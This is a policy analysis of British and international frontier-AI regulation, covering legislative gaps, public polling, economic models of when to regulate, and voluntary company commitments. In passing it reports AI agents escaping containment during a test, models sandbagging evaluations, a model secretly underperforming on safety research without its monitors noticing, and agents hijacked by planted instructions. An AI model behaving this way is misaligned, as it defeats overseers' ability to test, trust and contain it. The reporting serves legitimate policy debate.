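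Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident, what reporting requirements applied and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Ministers who rely on companies' goodwill especially need advisers who are independent of those companies.

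Byrne also wrote to the minister that month. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply left open the possibility of a law but did not commit him to any action.

### The ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, four of which concern information. AISI has no statutory power to obtain a model. Companies do not have to let anyone independent verify their safety claims, and they have no general duty to report incidents. Employees who reveal a danger have too little protection. The last two make each other worse, because when a company does not report an incident, its staff may be the only people able to tell a regulator.

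Another four criticisms concern what a developer should have to do before harm occurs. Britain has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk of them society should bear, so there is no standard by which a model can fail a test. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. They face too few controls on training and internal use of models, including on how securely they contain them. And the law does not require stronger safeguards when a release is irreversible, such as when a company publishes a model's weights.

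Ministers also have no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, even if AISI thinks the model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. People harmed by a model may struggle to establish who is liable and to get compensation.

The incidents of 2026 support some of these proposals better than others. A duty to report incidents promptly would have dealt directly with the delay over Medicare, at least in a country that had such a duty. A duty to submit models for testing before release, which Reynolds rejected in December, would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were already in a test when they escaped. Controls on containment would have been more useful. A lack of access wasn't the problem in AISI's own incident either, since AISI was running the model. Some of the worst failures of the year happened before any release, although the public argument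 has concentrated on testing before release.

A British law would also have the least reach on containment. The committee accepts that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. It says no single approach is enough and suggests five that might have to work together: specific laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

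The committee's economic case is weaker. It argues that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that rules would build that trust. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it says AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output. That figure is the gain from widespread adoption. To credit regulation with it, the committee would still need evidence that distrust is what holds businesses back and that a law would change their minds.

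Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also concluded that governments "risk being left behind". The committee had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It was mostly concerned with harm AI is already doing, such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It found existing law "patchy and confused", and objected that large developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their products.

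The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its argument does not depend on any forecast about superhuman machines, so the sceptics' objections barely apply to it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that Britain is moving too slowly on frontier AI safety in particular. A law that satisfied this committee could leave most of Byrne's ten gaps open. Ministers had until 14 November to respond to the report but had not done so three days later.

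### Starting before the danger is plain

The EU needed more than five years to obtain enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Britain has been building AISI's expertise since 2023, and Byrne's committee thinks the government will have to keep recruiting experts and updating their skills as long as the technology advances. MI5, the domestic security service, opened a centre to assess threats from AI only in October 2026. Technical safeguards may take longer still, because Parliament can require a company to contain its agents but can't provide a reliable way to do it.

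Governments can act quickly. Congress passed its drug law within a year of the thalidomide disaster, and China issued rules for generative AI in four months. Defenders of a slower pace can reasonably say that ministers would move as quickly if the danger became clear. But Congress already had a bill and a regulator when the disaster happened. Britain has an AI testing body but no published bill, and a crisis is a bad time to start drafting one.

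The premise supports preparation more strongly than a new law. A government could write a bill, recruit inspectors and agree thresholds with its allies before deciding whether to legislate. It could then respond faster without committing ministers now to rules they might regret. This is a sensible compromise if the work is under way. If Byrne is right that officials had not settled how or when to act by October, Britain had made little progress on preparation either.

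Others conclude from short forecasts that it is already too late for policy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that part of the AI safety community has given up on a political solution because AI might train its own successors without human help as early as the summer of 2027. They think this despair is premature. Their newsletter also reported on proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and on a new version of the FRONTIER Act that treats AI self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. If the shortest forecasts are right, however, even a law that took 12 months to pass would arrive late. Critics who believe those forecasts should want emergency powers and immediate agreements with companies more than a carefully designed regulator.

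### What the public wants

Polls find large majorities for regulating AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. Pew offered both worries on equal terms, so the question is a fairly demanding test of support for regulation.

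Gallup got a more lopsided result when it surveyed about 3,100 American adults in the spring of 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did mention a drawback of rules in this question, but it combined safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of stolen passwords. About four in five people in the same survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both safety rules and the lead, and Gallup did not ask them to choose.

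Support in Britain is just as broad. In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about proposals from ControlAI, which campaigns for strict controls. Eighty-seven per cent backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent backed a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. The first proposal is hard to object to because it doesn't say what would count as proof or what it would cost, and the lower figure for a ban suggests that support falls as the sacrifice becomes more obvious. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, asked a milder question in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people, and 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology.

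In February 2025, the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in the EU, in which 84 per cent thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency at work. Most also viewed robots and AI at work positively. The 84 per cent figure is weak evidence about frontier safety because the question was about employers, not catastrophic risk.

The most recent of these polls is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), whose title summarises its finding about American adults. A person could hold that view about the speed of AI and still believe that the government is doing what it can. Pew's question comes closest to asking about governments, but it concerns how far regulation will go, not how soon it will arrive.

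None of these questions mentions the drawback that worries Reynolds, losing access to foreign models. If pollsters asked people whether they would accept a weaker health service chatbot, or weaker defences against hackers, in return for a testing law, the result might be much closer.

People who favour regulation may also not care much about it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list, one per cent or fewer mentioned technology. In a similar Ipsos survey in Britain, immigration, the economy and the health service came far ahead of AI. Voters may have become more interested since the incidents of 2026, and some candidates in the American midterms campaigned on AI. But broad support gives ministers little reason to hurry when few people vote on the issue, which may partly explain their pace.

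### What the conclusion depends on

The argument that governments are moving too slowly does not depend on polls, because public opinion does not change how dangerous the models are. Public support affects whether a government can pass a law and whether voters will tolerate its downsides.

Critics need to show only that a dangerous capability could arrive before anyone has a safeguard against it, not that capability is outrunning every means of managing it. AISI's doubts about present methods make such a gap a serious possibility, even though ordinary security practice still works against most attacks.

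The argument depends mainly on the other three premises. If no severe harm were possible, governments could learn from accidents, as they usually have. If companies reliably restrained themselves, a law would add little. And if governments could build safeguards in a few weeks, they could safely wait for a clear warning. The evidence that safeguards take a long time to build is strong. The case that voluntary restraint is insufficient is fairly strong, because even the companies that paused have asked for intervention. The likelihood of severe harm remains the most disputed part.

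How much that dispute matters depends on what critics want the government to do. Harms on the scale of the Medicare breach would be enough to justify incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks on safety claims. A power to stop a model's release needs a larger danger to justify it, because it would do more harm to the developer and to people who would have benefited from the model. A ban on superintelligence needs the largest danger. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can therefore believe that Britain has been slow to set up incident reporting and is right not to rush into a ban.

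## The argument for waiting until there is better evidence

Because experts disagree so much about the likelihood of severe harm, some governments have decided to learn more before they legislate. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how large the most serious risks are.
2. The evidence will improve soon.
3. An early law may turn out to be wrong, and will be hard to repeal.
4. Waiting costs little.

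Few people dispute the first premise, but it settles nothing alone. Governments stockpile vaccines without knowing when the next pandemic will come.

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that his government would not rush to regulate AI, asking how it could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government said four months later, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, that premature binding measures could fail to address the risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument when he vetoed the state's SB 1047 in September 2024, saying he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

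Britain's current ministers rely on this argument less. In the December interview that Corbett reports, Reynolds said that domestic legislation could not put the brakes on the most advanced AI, which is a different objection from saying it is too early to legislate. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson warned in September that today's rules might not be enough as AI becomes more capable. The spokesperson thus accepted that Britain may need new rules, but not that it needs them now.

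### The evidence dilemma

After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), popularised the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a government that acts too soon may lock in ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, so neither ministers nor their critics can claim their endorsement.

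Their explanation of why evidence is scarce weakens the second premise. Researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and tests before release do not reliably predict what it will do afterwards. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Experiments have also shown that models can underperform during evaluations.

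Other obstacles are commercial. Developers know what data they used and what went wrong during training, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Better science may eventually make models easier to explain and test, but waiting for it will not remove companies' reasons for secrecy.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues, who considered work published before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, METR found that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's standard is looser, since it requires success only half the time, but that explains only part of the difference. The results of the randomised trial of AI help in a biology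 laboratory were also dated when they appeared in February 2026, because they covered mid-2025 models. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the assessment's chair and lead writers, explain that they had to publish an update between the annual editions.

Even so, a minister who waited through 2026 learned a good deal. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. Nothing since then has shown that they were wrong, but the Hugging Face attack gave officials new evidence about containment, and AISI's replay of its own incident added more. The second premise is therefore partly right. However, much of the new evidence came from accidents, and nobody wants to learn about the worst risks from accidents.

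### What waiting is worth

Waiting is valuable when people will know more later and cannot undo a decision they make now. Economists call this benefit option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a society unsure of the value of a wild landscape should hesitate to develop it, even when the expected profit is positive, because it can develop the land later but cannot restore it. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

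Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises increases the expected profit to $773, because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money.

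Ministers who want to wait treat passing a law as an irreversible investment, like building a factory. Critics can reply that releasing the weights of a powerful model is the irreversible step, which is closer to Arrow and Fisher's original case of developing a natural area. The option-value argument therefore doesn't support either side until somebody compares the harm from regulating too early with the harm from waiting too long.

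Suppose a law costs *K*, including compliance, enforcement and lost innovation, and fully prevents a harm of size *D*. The risk is real with probability *p*. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the risk is real, but if it is, the harm has a chance *h* of occurring during that year.

cost of acting now = *K*

expected cost of waiting = *p*(*hD* + *K*)

The second cost is multiplied by *p* because a government that waits suffers the harm, and pays for the law, only if the risk is real. Waiting is better when *phD* < (1 − *p*)*K*. The left side is the expected harm during the year, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding an unnecessary law.

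Let *K* be 10, *D* be 1,000 and *p* be 0.1. Acting now costs 10, while waiting costs 6 if *h* is 0.05 and 21 if *h* is 0.2. The two choices cost the same when *h* is 0.09, and waiting is better when *h* is lower than that. A government can therefore be right to wait even when the possible harm is a hundred times the cost of the law.

That result depends on the government learning the truth. If it learns nothing during the year, it will face the same choice at the end and pass the law whether or not the risk is real. Waiting then costs *phD* + *K*, which is always more than *K*. With *h* at 0.05, it costs 15. The government gains a little by paying for the law a year later and by seeing a year without harm, which is weak evidence of safety. In this example, such a year lowers *p* only from 10 per cent to about 9.5.

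Most real cases fall between these two. If the year has a chance *q* of revealing the truth, waiting is better when *phD* < *q*(1 − *p*)*K*. The table shows how much the result changes when only one assumption is changed.

| Assumption | Waiting is better if *h* is below |
|---|---|
| Original case | 9% |
| The law prevents only half of the harm | 18% |
| The year has a one in three chance of revealing the truth | 3% |
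| The harm is ten times larger | 0.9% |
| Repealing an unnecessary law would recover nine-tenths of its cost | 0.9% |
| The year reveals nothing | Never |

Repeal matters because a government has little reason to avoid a mistake it can mostly undo. Only the part of *K* that it cannot recover is a reason to wait. The second row supports the ministers' case, since critics often assume that a law would work.

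The same trade-off occurs in climate policy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Frontier AI resembles the second case on Bengio and colleagues' account, because evidence arrives slowly and the technology changes fast.

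*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal that waiting counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited and there will be a meaningful decision later. A firm that delays buying an AI system loses some profit, but a government that delays a safety law could lose far more than the law would have cost.

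### Economic models of the best pace

Economists have also modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove dangerous. In their models, "waiting" usually means slowing the technology, whereas ministers who wait for evidence delay legislation and let companies continue at their own pace.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can move, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a better one that might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a planner slightly more confident that one is unlikely. In the model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest, go slowly, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

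Their numerical example assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will eventually happen, after 20 years on average if it does. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Their formula also implies that a short wait provides little evidence about the risk. A year without disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of one from 20 per cent to 19.2, and ten years lower it to about 13.

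These results assume that the damage is large and grows with capability, that some adoption is irreversible, and that people learn about the danger over time, however much they use the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume small damages, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. They also say that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They call the work a first attempt, and their figure of 40 years is an illustration rather than a forecast.

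Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects the assumption about learning. Gans supposes that people discover harms by using a technology, in which case slowing adoption also slows the arrival of evidence.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 5 in each. Adopting it fully in the first period has an expected value of −0.5 in that period and reveals whether it is harmful. If adoption is reversible, the planner keeps the technology only if it proves safe, which adds an expected 0.63 in the second period after a 10 per cent discount. The total is +0.13, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If the planner cannot reverse the decision, any harm continues into the second period and the total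 falls to −0.95.

Applied to frontier AI, Gans's model gives more support to releasing systems that companies run on their own computers, and so can withdraw, than to releasing open weights. It also assumes that the regulator sees the harm and can then cut back adoption. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that companies must "ship product and learn" to address AI's risks, but this helps the public only if somebody outside the company learns too.

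Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Altman's remark and propose a compromise. A regulator would either allow a release or first require a trial with a limited number of users, after which it would approve the model or have it withdrawn. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers may be too optimistic about the safety of their models, expect to pay almost no tax, and release them anyway. They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a limited release. Their case for trials assumes that the developer can reverse a release, and it would fail if a model could do irreparable damage during the trial.

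In another paper, Gans finds that measures applied after the event, particularly liability, outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios. That is a serious argument against early rules for harms a company can pay for, but a much weaker one for a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets.

People can learn about a technology both by using it and by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. It assumes that nobody can scale the technology back, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the company undervalues harm to others or gains unusually much from success. Under these conditions, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period that it revises as evidence arrives. The limit restrains an overconfident company while leaving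 one that has learned something worrying free to go more slowly. The regulator must be able to measure "scale", which is hard when a software change can make the same model more capable.

Time can also reduce a danger if somebody uses it for research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. Safety research that used all of a laboratory's computing power would need about 17 months to close that gap, and the laboratory has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule would let the regulator keep both promises. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's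 judgments. Still, it shows why a regulator may have to choose its rules before it has the most important evidence, which is how productive safety research is.

None of these models supports waiting if the government cannot act on what it learns. Even Gans's case for fast adoption relies on a regulator that can reduce adoption later. Britain's ministers lack that power, so if evidence showed that an AI model was dangerous, they would have to ask the developer for help or Parliament for a law.

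### How quickly rules go out of date

Good evidence supports the third premise. Legislators who wanted to cover only the most powerful models have often set a threshold based on the number of calculations used in training, because developers can estimate it before a model exists. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 calculations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold, so it already covered many ordinary models as well as the few exceptional ones it was meant for.

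The EU's threshold for training compute also missed some capable models. In January 2025, five months after the AI Act entered into force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained the underlying model with less than half the computing power set by the threshold. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers had also learned to improve a model's answers by using more computing power while it works on a question. A threshold based on training does not count that computing power.

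Badly aimed rules do harm beyond the paperwork they create. Gans cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, in which patenting fell by 35 per cent after it seemed that product liability might be extended. The finding suggests that even the prospect of a rule can discourage innovation, and this loss is part of *K* in the worked case. However, fewer patents do not necessarily mean worse health for patients, and some of the lost products may have been unsafe.

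Such rules are not always hard to repeal. President Biden's order, which used a threshold of 10^26, lasted less than 15 months. In January 2025 his administration also issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and the weights of some powerful models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Both were executive measures, which a new president can undo far more easily than a statute.

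Statutes can allow for revision too. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold and designate models below it as posing a systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can change them. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules shows that legislators can also move a date quickly when they want to. The danger of outdated rules is therefore a strong reason to keep technical numbers out of a law's main text, but a weaker reason to have no law at all.

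### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Opponents of early regulation often say that AI policy should be "evidence-based". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published an essay called *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Both sides accept that evidence matters, but they disagree about how much a government needs before it acts and what counts as evidence.

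In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and nobody can collect data on a disaster that has never happened. They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

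The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. Cigarette makers publicly denied a danger that their own research indicated, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But a company can admit a general danger and still withhold details that would help legislators write a law. The heavy redactions in METR's study of Anthropic are an example, even if some of them protected legitimate secrets.

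Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). They want governments to use evidence and to help produce it through testing before release, disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. In their view, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as credible evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take responsibility for forming a scientific consensus.

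This is closer to the critics' position than the slogan suggests. Casper and colleagues also think regulation should first aim to find and study risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The two approaches still differ on how to treat a danger that research cannot confirm in advance. A government that insists on observed harm will always act too late on an unprecedented catastrophe, but it could justify almost any restriction if it accepted any plausible story.

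*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the academics who advised Governor Newsom after his veto, tries to avoid both mistakes. It takes up the evidence dilemma and counts predictions, experiments and the history of other technologies as evidence alongside observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. That prediction is reliable because physicists understand nuclear weapons well. Forecasts about AI have no comparable theory behind them, so they deserve some weight, but less. The report recommends transparency, incident reporting, outside assessment of risks and protection for whistleblowers, and several of these became duties in SB 53.

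### Rules that produce evidence

A law can improve the evidence. Duties to disclose test results and report incidents make the government more likely to learn something during a year of waiting, though they do not prevent harm directly.

In the worked case, with *K* at 10, *D* at 1,000, *p* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.03, acting now costs 10. If a year's wait has only a 20 per cent chance of revealing the truth, waiting costs 11.2. If a reporting law costing 1 raises that chance to 80 per cent, waiting costs 6.8, including the law, and is the best choice. The figures are invented, but they show that a government with good reasons to postpone a strict law may have equally good reasons to pass a small one now.

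Such rules are also less likely to go out of date. SB 53's requirement to report serious incidents within 15 days does not depend on knowing which capability will cause the next one. A bad definition of "incident" might make companies send useless reports or omit important ones, but officials can correct that more easily than they can correct a ban.

Researchers of different views support this approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to make radical efforts to keep their options open. On that view, a government loses some of its options if it lacks the information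 to choose between policies.

Bengio and colleagues describe new evaluation, disclosure, whistleblowing and incident-reporting measures in China, the EU and the United States, but think it is too early to know how useful these will be. Reports may be incomplete, and regulators need staff who can interpret them. A company may also fail to notice what its own system has done. For example, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on safety research.

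Incident reports give no warning of a catastrophe that arrives without smaller failures first. To anticipate one, a government would have to rely on tests, research inside the laboratories and reports of near misses. But the usual objections to an early safety law apply only weakly to a reporting duty, because it costs little and ministers can revise it. Britain has no such duty, so its ministers still rely on what the companies choose to tell them for much of what they know.

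## The argument for building expertise and defences before passing a law

The British state employs its own experts to test AI models, which gives ministers a source of knowledge besides what companies tell them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, puts such expertise at the centre of his policy. In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, he recalled the early factory laws, which achieved little until there were inspectors to enforce them. That history is a better argument against relying on a law alone than for delaying one, because an act of Parliament created the inspectors' posts and gave them their powers.

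Narayan also argues that a country has to be able to withstand attacks that no law will prevent. Asked at Labour's September conference about Jacob Coxon's warning of human extinction, he said that he took such warnings seriously, that "you have to harden and build your defenses", and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

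His view of the risks helps to explain these priorities. He told the conference that he focused mostly on a steady rise in cyberattacks. He was also concerned about AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and about models going beyond their instructions, but he thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to see such models as a threat to human existence. Someone who ranks the risks this way will naturally spend first on repairing government software, though this will seem less useful to people who worry most about losing control of AI, because those repairs would not contain an AI agent in a Californian laboratory. Narayan wants a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

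Narayan is less opposed to legislation than his best-known remark suggests. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne that ministers were still examining how the "regulatory framework" needed to respond, and enclosed his Times article as a statement of the government's approach (Narayan, 2026). A few days later he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In the October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". These statements are compatible, but they leave open what would make a law necessary.

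### What the approach has produced

AISI is the most developed part of the programme. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) said it had more than 100 technical specialists and that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The EU AI Office has far greater legal powers but fewer than half as many people working on AI safety.

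Its work has been useful to developers as well as ministers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had tested more than 30 models and found a way round the safeguards of every system it attacked. But the attacks were getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Testing whether a safeguard works requires people with the skill to attack it, and a law could not have supplied that skill.

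The figures for hardening government systems are harder to interpret. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (collections of a program's files) across 18 departments. That averages about 75 per department and two or three per repository. He did not say how many were serious, how many conventional scanning tools would have caught, or what share of the government's code the pilots covered. These details matter because one flaw in a benefits system can be more serious than many flaws in software that outsiders cannot reach.

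Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports his warning that a major attack on Britain like the Medicare breach in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable". About six weeks later, the Department for Work and Pensions took down its online services after a successful attack. The attack shows that the defences were still incomplete when ministers were citing them as a reason not to rush into a law, although it does not show that the hardening work was ineffective.

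Planning for incidents caused by AI agents had only begun. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport were working out how the government should establish what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support the people affected. Narayan called these "first steps". The plans also depend on somebody telling the government promptly about an incident. In the Medicare case, even a well-rehearsed response team would not have known about the incident for about three months.

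The political arrangements for AI are newer than AISI. Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* how Burnham brought the AI minister into cabinet in July and scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had set up AISI. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, now reports to the prime minister, who has since added his own cabinet committee. AI clearly has more seniority in Whitehall, but it will take longer to tell whether the government has become more competent. It could become less competent if officials spend the next year working out who is responsible for what.

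### Testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also depends on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major models before and after release, and later that year the predecessor and AISI jointly tested models from both companies. Congress initially set aside up to $10 million for the American body in 2024, less than a tenth of the £100 million Britain had committed to its own team the year before.

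Cooperation has led to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a user's web browser. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, whereas a regulator that had to serve notices and wait for replies might have taken weeks. OpenAI also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

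CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and in the same month it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. But CAISI could run these tests only after the model's release. It needs the developer's consent to test a model earlier, when its findings could still prevent an irreversible mistake.

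Agreements also leave a testing body exposed to changes of government. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the American institute's name and gave it more responsibility for promoting American industry, without needing a vote in Congress. Companies' written promise to the White House in September 2026 to "self-police" also depends on goodwill.

### What companies promised and what they did

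Ministers who rely on cooperation can point to three years of written promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed a plan for governments to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major laboratory that had allowed Britain's institute anything close to pre-release testing. Access improved later that year, but for the first several months the institute could do little about a company that was slow to keep its promise.

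Sixteen companies made more precise promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. By the next summit, in February 2025, each was to publish a safety framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. METR counted 12 of the 20 companies as having published frameworks by the end of 2025, including most of the leading American developers.

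Some companies that published a framework missed other deadlines. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish its model card, the document describing the model and its safety tests. In a letter coordinated by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026), more than 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

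The most systematic study covers a different set of promises, which companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on each promise, based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights against theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise.

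These scores measure public evidence, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score badly. This matters most for the security of model weights, where a company has good reason not to publish its precautions. For 11 of these companies, there was no public evidence on whether they were keeping their promise to protect weights from thieves and hostile states. But a government that relies on voluntary commitments needs some way of knowing that companies are keeping them.

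Companies can also change their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready in advance, arguing that stopping while others continued would help nobody. Both companies explained their changes publicly. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, but it is also the standard argument for a rule that binds every developer at once.

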